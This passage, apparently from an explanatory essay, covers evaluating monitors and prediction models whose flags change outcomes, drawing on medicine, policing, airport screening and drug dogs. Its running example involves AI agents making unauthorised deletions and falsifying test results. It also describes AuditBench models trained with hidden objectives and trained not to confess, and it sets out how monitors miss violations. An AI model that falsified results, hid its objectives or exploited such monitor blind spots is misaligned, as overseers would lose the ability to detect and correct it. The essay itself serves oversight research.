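| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Under the old policy, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 70 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 70 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones. The model appears to have improved because its AUC rose to 0.70, even though 20 more patients died.

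The proof assumes that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only some patients, chosen using the model, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that neither group's outcome is certain. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment never makes survival less likely, the AUC can't fall. The model does harm whenever the new policy takes treatment away from people who would have benefited from it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so validating it on old records can't show whether using it will hurt anyone.

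These conditions are simpler than those in most hospitals. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, in which some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

The reverse case is just as misleading. Suppose a model rates 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without treatment 40 of the high-risk group and 20 of the low-risk group would have heart attacks. The model's AUC would be 0.62. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, so 20 patients in each group have heart attacks. The AUC drops to 0.50, which makes the model look no better than chance, even though doctors used it to prevent 20 heart attacks.

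Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight combinations of the old policy, the kind of outcome and the change in AUC. Of the four in which AUC rises, two involve harm and two involve benefit, and the four in which it falls split the same way. Someone who knows only that AUC rose after deployment therefore can't tell whether patients are better off.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative at first. The radiotherapy model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them now survive, and that gap should prompt questions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if the new policy changed nobody's treatment or changed it where treatment makes no difference.

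The hospital may wrongly treat the mismatch as a technical fault and update the model. The new version predicts 30% survival, the hospital withholds radiotherapy as before, 30% survive, and the model is calibrated again. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues published a general theory of situations like this, in which people act on predictions and their actions change the outcomes. They called it performative prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises their definition of performative stability as a point where predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. With the updated model, the hospital has reached such a point, even though 20 patients die unnecessarily.

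*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be well calibrated on outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is its average error on those outcomes. For example, a 50% forecast that turned every case into a coin toss would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Most deaths in hospital after a cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw life support, so self-fulfilling prognoses could be common. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 2,391 patients who were in a coma after resuscitation. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew or limited life support, or from organ failure or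 another arrest. If a study counted all these deaths as poor outcomes, they would make up 81% of its poor outcomes, even though nobody had seen how these patients would have fared under full treatment.

Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts, in groups of three or four, to estimate each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All experts thought so |
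|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The headline figure of 63.8% includes any patient to whom at least one expert in the group gave a one-in-a-hundred chance. The last row suggests that few of these patients had a good chance. But the experts were estimating an outcome that no one can observe, and knowing that the patients had died may have made them more pessimistic. Doctors at the treating hospital also gave lower estimates than outsiders did.

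Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. It excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. By day 14, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable test results, and none of them had a good outcome a year later. With so few patients, the true recovery rate could still be as high as one in five. But a Korean registry and an Italian study, both from settings where doctors did not withdraw life support, also found no false alarms for any pair of the recommended tests.

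Single early signs were much less reliable. Among patients who went on to do well, 5 of 29 (17%) lacked pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week, and 2 of 19 (11%) had a highly abnormal EEG, a recording of brain activity. By the second week, these rates had fallen to 3% and zero. Doctors often withdraw life support between days 3 and 10. If they had done so because of missing reflexes alone, some patients who would have recovered would have died, and researchers would have counted those deaths as correct predictions.

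The German study does not entirely rule out self-fulfilment. Doctors and families knew the test results, so a bad result may have led to less intensive care. Some of the excluded patients might also have been able to recover, although their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued treatment.

### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals use sepsis alerts to start treatment early, and the treatment can affect both the alert and the record used to score it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied a widely used model from the software company Epic across 77,582 hospital stays. The study scored the model three times, each time counting only predictions made before a certain point.

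| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A model with access to those orders gets credit for predicting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Without those orders, this model ranked patients no better than chance. Some of the drop in performance may reflect how little data exists early in a stay, but an alert after treatment has begun is of little use anyway. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments.

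Epic has since replaced the model with a better one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis.

The alerts may still have inflated these figures. The study's definition of sepsis required that doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient with failing organs, the patient may then meet the definition even without an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. But the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so a steady rate suggests only that the new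 alerts create no more such cases than the old ones did.

The comparison between versions has a similar weakness. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background, so any case that an alert helped create would tend to favour the new version.

### Finding out what would have happened

**Silent running** is the simplest remedy. Before deployment, the system records its flags without showing them to anyone, so nobody can act on them. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for surgical patients, notes that a silent phase can also show whether live data arrive on time and how many alerts staff would face.

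Running a system silently raises an ethical problem, because it may correctly flag a disaster in progress and no one would act on it. A company should decide in advance which flags people will act on, such as warnings of irreversible damage, and have someone outside the evaluation watch for them. The accuracy figure then covers only the remaining flags. Silent running is also hard to repeat. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals depended on the alerts. And silent running doesn't help if people act on the same signs without the AI, as doctors do when they notice missing reflexes.

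**Randomly withholding some flags** lets the company estimate precision after deployment. Suppose it withholds a random tenth of the flags that would pause an agent, which comes to 159 flags. About 60 of these are followed by violations, so the company estimates precision at 38%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 45%. The drawback is that a pause would have prevented about 45 of those violations.

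Withholding some flags may be acceptable if the violations are minor and reversible, or if the agents work in an isolated test environment, but not if an agent may be about to leak patients' records. Ansari and colleagues raise the same objection in medicine: once an alert is part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk. If staff have time to act on only some flags, choosing at random among those of similar urgency avoids most of the problem, because some would have gone unanswered anyway.

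A hospital can instead randomise staff, giving some of them access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other staff's patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether deployment is safe. It measures whether the model helps patients, which matters more than the model's accuracy but is not the same thing.

**Scoring only on earlier evidence** lets the company act on every flag. The company cuts each transcript off at the moment of the flag and asks reviewers whether the agent had already broken a rule or begun to. If the rule forbids attempting an unauthorised deletion, reviewers can see the attempt even though the pause stopped the deletion. This works less well for early warnings. If the monitor flags an agent that has only listed the backup folder, reviewers can't tell from the transcript what the agent would have done next.

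When none of these is possible, people can delay acting. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a trial protocol for cardiac arrest patients, bars doctors from withdrawing life support over a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours or later. The physician who makes the assessment does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawal.

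Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that adds back the outcomes people prevented. If the company knows that pausing stops three-quarters of violations, it can infer from the 150 that still occurred that there would have been 600 without pauses, and precision is 37.7% again. But the correction needs a sound estimate of how well pausing works, which is hard to get unless the company withheld some pauses at random.

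### Patrols that confirm their own predictions

When an AI learns from what people found by following its flags, its errors can grow from one round to the next. The best-known demonstration is Lum and Isaac's study of Oakland, described earlier, although it did not examine a real deployment, as The Markup (2021) points out. The study used the algorithm of PredPol, a system in which each crime temporarily raises the expected rate of further crimes in the same area. Lum and Isaac compared its predictions with an estimate, based on public health surveys, of where drug users lived. They found that the algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol says its system uses no data on race, but police records can produce the same disparity without it.

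Ensign and Friedler modelled the loop as an urn of coloured balls, with red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

Suppose an officer has the same chance of discovering a crime in either area. The share of red balls then settles at a random value, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn started with, so the share doesn't reveal that the areas are alike. If the chance is instead 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes to B every day.

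In a simulation using figures for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, the urn model sent 100% of patrols to the busier area, which should have received 56.7%. Adding residents' crime reports, which don't depend on where police go, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

The fix discounts discoveries in proportion to how often police patrolled each area. If the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discovers a crime on 10% of days in both, the records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The system then discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each, the correct ratio. The inverse probability weighting used for audit samples would give the same ratio. With this correction, the urn in the Oakland simulations settled near the true shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them.

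The correction has two limits that matter for AI monitors. It works only if every area has some chance of a visit, just as every transcript must have some chance of an audit. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they arrest people in one area for things they would ignore in the other, the discounted records will still be biased.

### A monitor retrained on its own confirmed flags

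Suppose the company now retrains its monitor, labelling the 978 confirmed flags as violations and everything else as clean, including the transcripts nobody read. The running example has four kinds of transcript. Half of the 1,000 violations are unauthorised deletions and half are falsified test results. The clean transcripts consist of 440 deletions that a manager had approved in a separate system, which the reviewers don't check, and all the others.

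Assume also, for simplicity, that the retrained monitor flags every transcript of a given kind if most of that kind were labeled "violation", and none otherwise. The second round uses 100,000 new transcripts with the same mix.

| Kind of transcript | Total | Flagged, round 1 | Confirmed, round 1 | Flagged, round 2 | Confirmed, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletion | 500 | 400 | 388 | 500 | 485 |
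| Falsified test result | 500 | 200 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Approved deletion (clean) | 440 | 440 | 396 | 440 | 396 |
| Other clean | 98,560 | 550 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,590 | 978 | 940 | 881 |

The monitor stops flagging falsified results because 306 of the 500 were labeled "clean". Of those 306, 300 had that label only because the first monitor had missed them. The monitor keeps flagging approved deletions because they had fooled the reviewers nine times in ten.

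| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate | 61.5% | 93.7% |
| True precision | 37.7% | 53.2% |
| True recall | 60% | 50% |

Retraining helped by removing 550 false flags that reviewers had rejected. But the confirmation rate rose by 32 points and precision by only 15, while the monitor stopped catching half of all violations. A third round would produce the same labels and the same monitor, so the company has reached a stable point like the hospital's. Real training changes a monitor less abruptly than this rule does, but in the same direction.

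Retraining also makes the earlier false-flag test out of date. Reviewers accepted 40% of false flags in round 1 but 90% in round 2, because retraining removed the ones they found easy to reject. If the company corrects the new confirmation rate with the old 40%, it will estimate precision at 94%. Using the new 90% gives the correct figure of 53%.

The same thing can happen without retraining if the company uses confirmed flags to set thresholds. In round 1 it confirmed about four times as many flags for deletions (784) as for falsified results (194), although the two violations are equally common. If it responds by lowering the threshold for deletions and raising it for falsified results, the next counts will be even more lopsided.

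To break the loop, the company has to train on some transcripts that the monitor did not choose. A random audit of 2,000 unflagged transcripts would find about six with falsified results. Each stands for 49 transcripts, so together they represent about 295 violations that the first training set had labelled clean. Six examples are too few to teach a model much, and weighting each one 49 times as heavily makes training unstable, so the company may need to search for more transcripts like them.

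Weighting doesn't correct the labels on the 396 approved deletions, because the reviewers' verdicts on them are wrong. The company has to check deletions against the approval records before it uses the labels. It should also keep part of each audit out of training, because a monitor trained on a set of verdicts will agree with them more often than with new ones.

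## Testing against evidence the AI could not have shaped

Keeping part of an audit out of training stops the monitor from learning those verdicts, but the verdicts still come from people who may share the monitor's blind spots. The company can get more independent evidence by planting cases whose answers it already knows, using outcomes that other people recorded without seeing the monitor's flags, or looking for faults that anyone can reproduce.

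### Threat images at airports

Many airports test their security officers with software that projects a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it projected the threat. The airport knows which bags have a projected threat, so it can calculate the share each officer catches without asking for anyone's opinion.

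Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Overall, officers caught 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for projected threats, which averaged about 90% in the later periods.

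The projected images are therefore useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real threats an officer would catch. Even comparisons require many images, since on average each officer had to see 125 in half a year before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers.

The 79% depends on how hard the airport made its tests, so it is not the catch rate for real smugglers either. The odds of catching an item were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest.

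### Language models with hidden behaviours

AI researchers plant cases by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking auditors to find out how. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI investigator instead.

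Researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another AI judged whether any of them matched. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue.

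These success rates measure something like recall. Nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without lowering the score, so the rates don't show how often an auditor's guesses are right. Anyone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining any models. The list is now public, so a future investigator trained on it might do well for that reason alone.

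Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If the benchmark had contained only the easiest type, the problem would have looked nearly solved, because the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of those runs with the best tool. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

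Nobody knows which type best resembles a model that develops a hidden behaviour without anyone intending it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all their models may be too easy, because narrow, deliberate training leaves traces that tools can detect.

### Checking that planted cases are realistic

A planted case can mislead because it is unrepresentative of real cases or because something about it reveals that it is a test.

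Suppose the company in the running example plants 200 violations to measure its monitor's recall. To make them realistic, it copies the mix in its confirmed flags, four-fifths of which were for deletions, so it plants 160 unauthorised deletions and 40 falsified test results. The monitor catches 80% of the deletions and 40% of the falsified results, as it does with real violations. That is 144 of the 200, a measured recall of 72%, when the true recall is 60%.

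The estimate is too high because the company copied the mix of violations in the confirmed flags, which are mostly deletions, while real violations are split evenly between the two kinds. Deletions dominate the confirmed flags mainly because the monitor is better at catching them, so the test mix partly reflects what the monitor already catches. Weighting the two kinds equally lowers the estimate to 60%, the average of the monitor's catch rates of 80% for deletions and 40% for the other kind. The weights should come from a random audit. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

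The company should also compare how often the monitor catches planted violations with how often it catches real violations of the same kind found in a random audit. Such an audit finds so few violations that the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

Testing whether planted cases are recognisable is easier. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 airport security officers to search images that other officers had already rated for realism. In about one image in six, the projected threat lay at a different angle from everything else and looked out of place. Officers found these threats more easily. Without the poor alignment, the share of projected threats that officers missed at the airport would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. An effect this small probably doesn't explain most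 of the gap that Buser and colleagues found between projected images and covert tests.

The problem can be larger in language models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, asked an AI judge to distinguish the step-by-step reasoning of models with planted behaviours from that of the original model. They tested 80 published models that followed a secret rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. The models' reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means it was indistinguishable from the original's, with the judge right only half the time. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made them significantly more natural.

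Unrealistic models can also make an auditing tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues examined 19 other models with harmless planted quirks, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool revealed the quirk more reliably in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A researcher who tested the tool only on models that had lost general knowledge might wrongly discard it.

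The company can run a simpler test on its monitor. It takes 100 clean transcripts and edits them with the same software it uses to insert violations, but makes only harmless changes. The monitor normally flags 1% of clean transcripts. If it flags 20 of the edited ones, it is reacting to signs of editing, and its catch rate on planted violations probably overstates how well it catches real ones. The same check is useful for the transcripts in a false-flag test.

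### Hospital records and a child-welfare score

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer model calculates a risk score that helps staff decide whether to investigate. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, from the Auckland University of Technology, explains that the developers trained the model to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Removal depends partly on the child-welfare system's decisions, so a model could predict it well by learning patterns in those decisions.

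*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) used a measure with a similar weakness. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action. But child-welfare staff also decide whether to take further action, and they may do so for reasons other than danger to the child.

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) checked the score against injury records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital, using referrals from April 2010 to May 2016. The score could not have affected how staff handled those referrals, because the county introduced the tool in August 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019).

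Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the 5% of children who scored highest with the 50% who scored lowest. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* reports abuse-related injury rates of 2.0 per 1,000 in the high-risk group and 0.2 in the low-risk group. The score had no link with cancer. This was a useful check because a link would have suggested that the score was picking up something other than danger at home, such as errors in matching the records.

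The tenfold difference is good evidence that the score tracks real harm, but it doesn't mean the score identifies most of the children who will be harmed. Among 100,000 referred children, 5,000 would be in the high-risk group and 50,000 in the low-risk group. At the reported rates, each group would have about ten abuse-related injuries, and most children in the high-risk group would have none.

The hospital records also have weaknesses. Doctors who know that a family has been reported before may be quicker to attribute an injury to abuse, and the score draws on administrative records that may contain the same history. In the low-risk group, doctors attributed only about one in 25 injuries to abuse, so slightly more or fewer such attributions could change the rate considerably. Vaithianathan and colleagues also found more injuries of any kind among high-risk children, a result that depends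 less on doctors' suspicions.

Poverty could explain part of the link if poorer families have higher scores and take their children to emergency departments more often. The cancer result doesn't rule this out, because a child with cancer will usually need hospital treatment whatever the family's habits. The study could also have missed injuries treated elsewhere, and it matched children to hospital records by probability, so some matches may be wrong. Foster care may have prevented some injuries among high-risk children, which would make the score look less accurate than it was. A study of old referrals can't show whether children became safer once staff began to use the score.

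### Faults that anyone can reproduce

If an AI claims that a file will crash a program, someone can test this by opening the file on another computer. A crash establishes that the fault exists, regardless of how persuasive the AI's explanation was. A failing software test can do the same, and so can a server log showing that an agent deleted a backup.

The AI may have written the test, though, and a test also fails if it expects the wrong answer. A reviewer should check the expected result against the program's documentation, run the test on a clean copy, then repair only the alleged fault and run the test again. If it still fails, the AI has probably misidentified the cause.

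A crash alone doesn't show how serious a fault is, because that depends on who can trigger it and what they would gain. On Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard, flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory have severity ratings from low to critical.

Reproducing a fault also reveals nothing about the faults the AI missed. Failing to reproduce one doesn't prove the AI wrong either, since some faults appear only under unusual timing or settings. If the company counted only reproducible violations, it would have to leave out flags for problems such as evasive reasoning.

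### Drug-detection dogs in the field and in tests

Courts have had to decide whether field records or controlled tests are better evidence that a police dog can detect drugs. In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and his dog Aldo alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for methamphetamine. At a later stop Aldo alerted to the truck again, and Wheetley found nothing of interest.

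Officer Wheetley kept field records only of alerts that led to arrests, so his records could not show how often his drug-detection dog, Aldo, was wrong. Florida's Supreme Court ruled that police must produce full field records, including alerts where they found no drugs. It thought full records could help expose handlers who prompt their dogs to alert.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion gives two reasons for distrusting field records. If a dog ignores a car containing drugs, the police usually don't search it, so nobody discovers the miss. If the dog alerts and police find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were well hidden or no longer there. The Court considered controlled tests a better measure of reliability because their designers know where the drugs are.

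The Court was right about both weaknesses, but a test with known answers isn't enough if the handler knows them too. Wheetley said he hid the drugs for Aldo's training exercises himself, and the logs showed that Aldo always found them. Harris's lawyers argued that the training may have included too little blind testing, but the Court did not consider this argument because they had not raised it at trial.

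Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested what happens when handlers expect a find. They had 18 dog-handler teams each carry out eight searches of rooms in a church. The researchers hid no drug or explosive scents, but they told handlers that in some searches a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. In some searches, they also hid food or toys to attract the dogs.

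The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong, and only 15% of searches produced no alert. Handlers reported about as many alerts on average with the paper as without it, but when it was present, they reported more alerts beside it than elsewhere. The paper influenced where alerts occurred more than the food and toys did. This suggests that the handlers' beliefs affected the results more than the dogs' own interest in the decoys did.

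Ensminger and Papet (2011) raise several objections in *Cueing and Probable Cause*. The experimenters had briefly carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms, so the dogs might have smelled traces. Every room had held the bags at some point that day, so there was no clean room for comparison. Nobody filmed the searches, so it is impossible to tell whether handlers prompted their dogs or reported alerts that never happened. A handler who has been told a scent is present is also in a different position from an officer with a hunch at a traffic stop.

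Leftover scent could explain some of the alerts, but not why they clustered around the paper. No dog alerted near the doors where the bags had been. The lack of film matters less for judging the team, because police will search a car whether the dog alerted or the handler only thought it did. A more serious limitation is that the experimenters encouraged handlers to expect a scent in every search, so the study can't show how many false alerts there would have been without that expectation.

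In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) had 20 professional and 39 amateur dog-handler teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. There, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the amateur teams gave a false alert, although nobody had told them that the area contained a scent.

Half the handlers knew that the three areas held only two scents, and knowing this made no significant difference to false alerts. But the comparison was a weak test of expectation. Many teams had missed one of the first two scents, so even informed handlers could think that one remained. In a survey afterwards, informed and uninformed handlers reported similar expectations about the last area.

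Some trainers have adopted a better test. NPR reported in 2017 that Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs, and neither the dog's handler nor the person running the test knows the result. Sometimes there are no drugs to find in several searches in a row. Some new teams failed such a sequence, and Helfers thinks they couldn't stop expecting drugs to be there.

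| Evidence | Drugs the dog missed | False alerts | Handler's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field records | Mostly unknown | Uncertain, because drugs may be hidden or recently removed | Mixed up with the dog's own errors |
| Test where the handler knows the answer | Known, but probably too few | Known, but probably too few | May improve the score |
| Double-blind test with some empty searches | Known | Known | Can't draw on the answer |

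Even a perfectly designed test measures only recall and specificity, while a court wants to know how likely a car is to contain drugs when the dog alerts. Suppose a dog detects drugs in 95% of the cars that contain them and falsely alerts to 10% of the others. If half the cars it sniffs contain drugs, 90% of its alerts are correct. If only one in 20 does, 33% are correct. Estimating the share of sniffed cars that contain drugs requires information from the field.

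Field records can also show that a dog adds little. A police officer told NPR that his department's dogs alert about 99% of the time because officers already know what is in the car. If 60% of the cars the dogs sniff contain drugs, searching only after an alert could raise the success rate to 60.6% at most, so the dog would mainly give the officers permission to search.

### Estimating what two monitors both missed

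Planted cases and reproducible faults don't show how many real violations remain undiscovered. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate that number from the overlap between two searches. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and release them. If 60% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60% of all the fish.

The company can do the same with two monitors. Let *n₁* and *n₂* be the numbers of real violations that each catches, and *m* the number that both catch. If the monitors' successes are independent, the share of the second monitor's catches that the first also caught estimates the first monitor's recall:

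recall of first monitor = m / n₂

total violations = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first monitor catches 600 violations, the second catches 500, and 300 appear in both sets. The first monitor caught 300 of the second's 500, so its estimated recall is 60%, and the estimated total is 600 × 500 / 300, or 1,000. Together the monitors found 800 different violations, so about 200 remain undetected. All these estimates are correct in the running example.

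But two monitors built from similar models will tend to catch and miss the same violations. Their overlap is then larger than chance would produce, which makes the estimated total too low. The table shows what happens if the overlap grows while each monitor catches as many violations as before.

| | Independent monitors | Both find falsified results harder | Very similar monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
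| Caught by both | 300 | 340 | 450 |
| Caught by at least one | 800 | 760 | 650 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 882 | 667 |
| Estimated missed by both | 200 | 122 | 17 |
| Actually missed by both | 200 | 240 | 350 |

If the monitors were very similar, the company would think it had found almost all the violations when it had missed more than a third of them.

The error in the middle column can be fixed by making a separate estimate for each kind of case. Suppose the first monitor catches 400 of the 500 unauthorised deletions and 200 of the 500 falsified results, while the second catches 350 and 150. If the monitors are independent within each kind, both catch 280 of the same deletions and 60 of the same falsified results. The estimates are then 500 for each kind, which add up to the correct total. This doesn't help with very similar monitors, which miss the same individual cases within each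 kind.

Planted violations can reveal such shared blind spots. If the company plants 100 of each kind, the first monitor should miss about 80 of the 200 and the second about 100. If the monitors' errors were independent, about 40 violations would get past both. If 70 do, the company shouldn't trust the estimated total.

Mistaken confirmations cause a similar error. Suppose the second monitor also flags the 396 approved deletions that reviewers wrongly confirmed among the first monitor's flags, and the reviewers confirm them again. With independent monitors, the overlap rises from 300 to 696 and the second monitor's count from 500 to 896, so the first monitor's estimated recall rises from 60% to 78%.

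A second detector that works differently, such as a fixed rule applied to server logs, is less likely to share the first monitor's blind spots, but both may miss violations that leave few traces anywhere. Employees' reports have the same weakness, and they serve as the second detector in OpenAI's 100% recall figure, which is in effect a capture-recapture estimate.

Detectors can also overlap too little. If one monitor mainly catches deletions and the other mainly catches falsified results, few violations will appear in both sets, and the estimated total will be too high.

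Auditing a random sample of all transcripts avoids both problems, because what people read is chosen by chance. But it provides a much smaller overlap than a second monitor would, so the margin of error is wider.

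## Putting the corrections together and reporting the result

The company in the running example can now correct its original figures of 61.5% precision and 98% recall. It can use its review of the 1,590 flags, a false-flag test in which reviewers accepted 80 of 200 false flags, and a random audit in which blind reviewers found 8 violations in 2,000 unflagged transcripts.

| Step | Violations caught | Violations missed | Precision | Recall |
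|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 978 | 20 | 61.5% | 98.0% |
| Correct for swayed reviewers | 600 | 20 | 37.7% | 96.8% |
| Add the audit of unflagged transcripts | 600 | 394 | 37.7% | 60.4% |
| True figures | 600 | 400 | 37.7% | 60.0% |

The first correction uses how often reviewers confirm false flags (40%) and true flags (97%). The second scales up the eight cases found in the audit.

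Both estimates are uncertain. With only 200 false flags in the test, the estimate of precision ranges from 29% to 44%, which means the monitor caught between about 466 and 705 violations. The audit's estimate of the number missed ranges from about 170 to 775. Recall could therefore be as low as 38% (fewest caught, most missed) or as high as 81% (most caught, fewest missed).

That range is deliberately wide, because recall would reach either end only if both estimates were at their limits at the same time. If their errors are independent, the usual way of combining them gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 78%. This is barely wider than the 44% to 78% from the audit alone, so more than nine-tenths of the uncertainty in recall comes from having found only eight missed violations.

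### Why the order matters

Recall is a ratio, so the company has to correct both counts before it divides. If it adds the audit but doesn't correct the 978 confirmations, it gets the inflated recall of 71% calculated earlier. It might then try to correct the 71% with the formula for swayed reviewers, which gives (71 − 40) / (97 − 40), or 55%. That number is meaningless because the formula applies to the share of flags that reviewers confirm, while the 71% is a share of estimated violations. The mistake would be easy to miss because 55% is close to the right answer.

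The company also needs to correct each group of verdicts separately, using error rates from people who worked under the same conditions. The 40% error rate applies to reviewers who had read the monitor's explanation, and the auditors had not read it. Using that rate to correct the audit would give a negative estimate of missed violations.

The free R package *PVBcorrect* offers several corrections for partial verification, but they all assume the verdicts are correct, so the company would have to correct its flag verdicts first. The methods are also less well tested on rare problems. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, report good performance at low prevalence, but the lowest prevalence they simulated was 10%, ten times the rate of violations in the running example.

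### When nobody measured a quantity

Suppose the company will rely on the monitor only if its recall is at least 50%, meaning it catches at least as many violations as it misses. If it caught 600, it can have missed at most 600, or one in every 164 unflagged transcripts.

Without an audit, the records are compatible with almost any recall, from below 1% if every unflagged transcript contained a violation to 96.8% if the 20 accidental discoveries were the only misses. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, call such limits identification bounds and distinguish them from confidence intervals. The bounds rest on no assumptions about unchecked cases, so reading 2,000 transcripts hardly narrows them when 96,410 remain unread. The audit is informative only because the company chose those 2,000 at random.

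Bounds this wide don't help anyone decide. The company can instead vary the unmeasured quantity over a range it can defend, report the resulting range of recall, and find the value of the unmeasured quantity at which the decision would change. Statisticians call the last step a tipping-point analysis. According to *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024), this analysis may appeal to researchers who struggle to name the right value but have a sense of which values are implausible.

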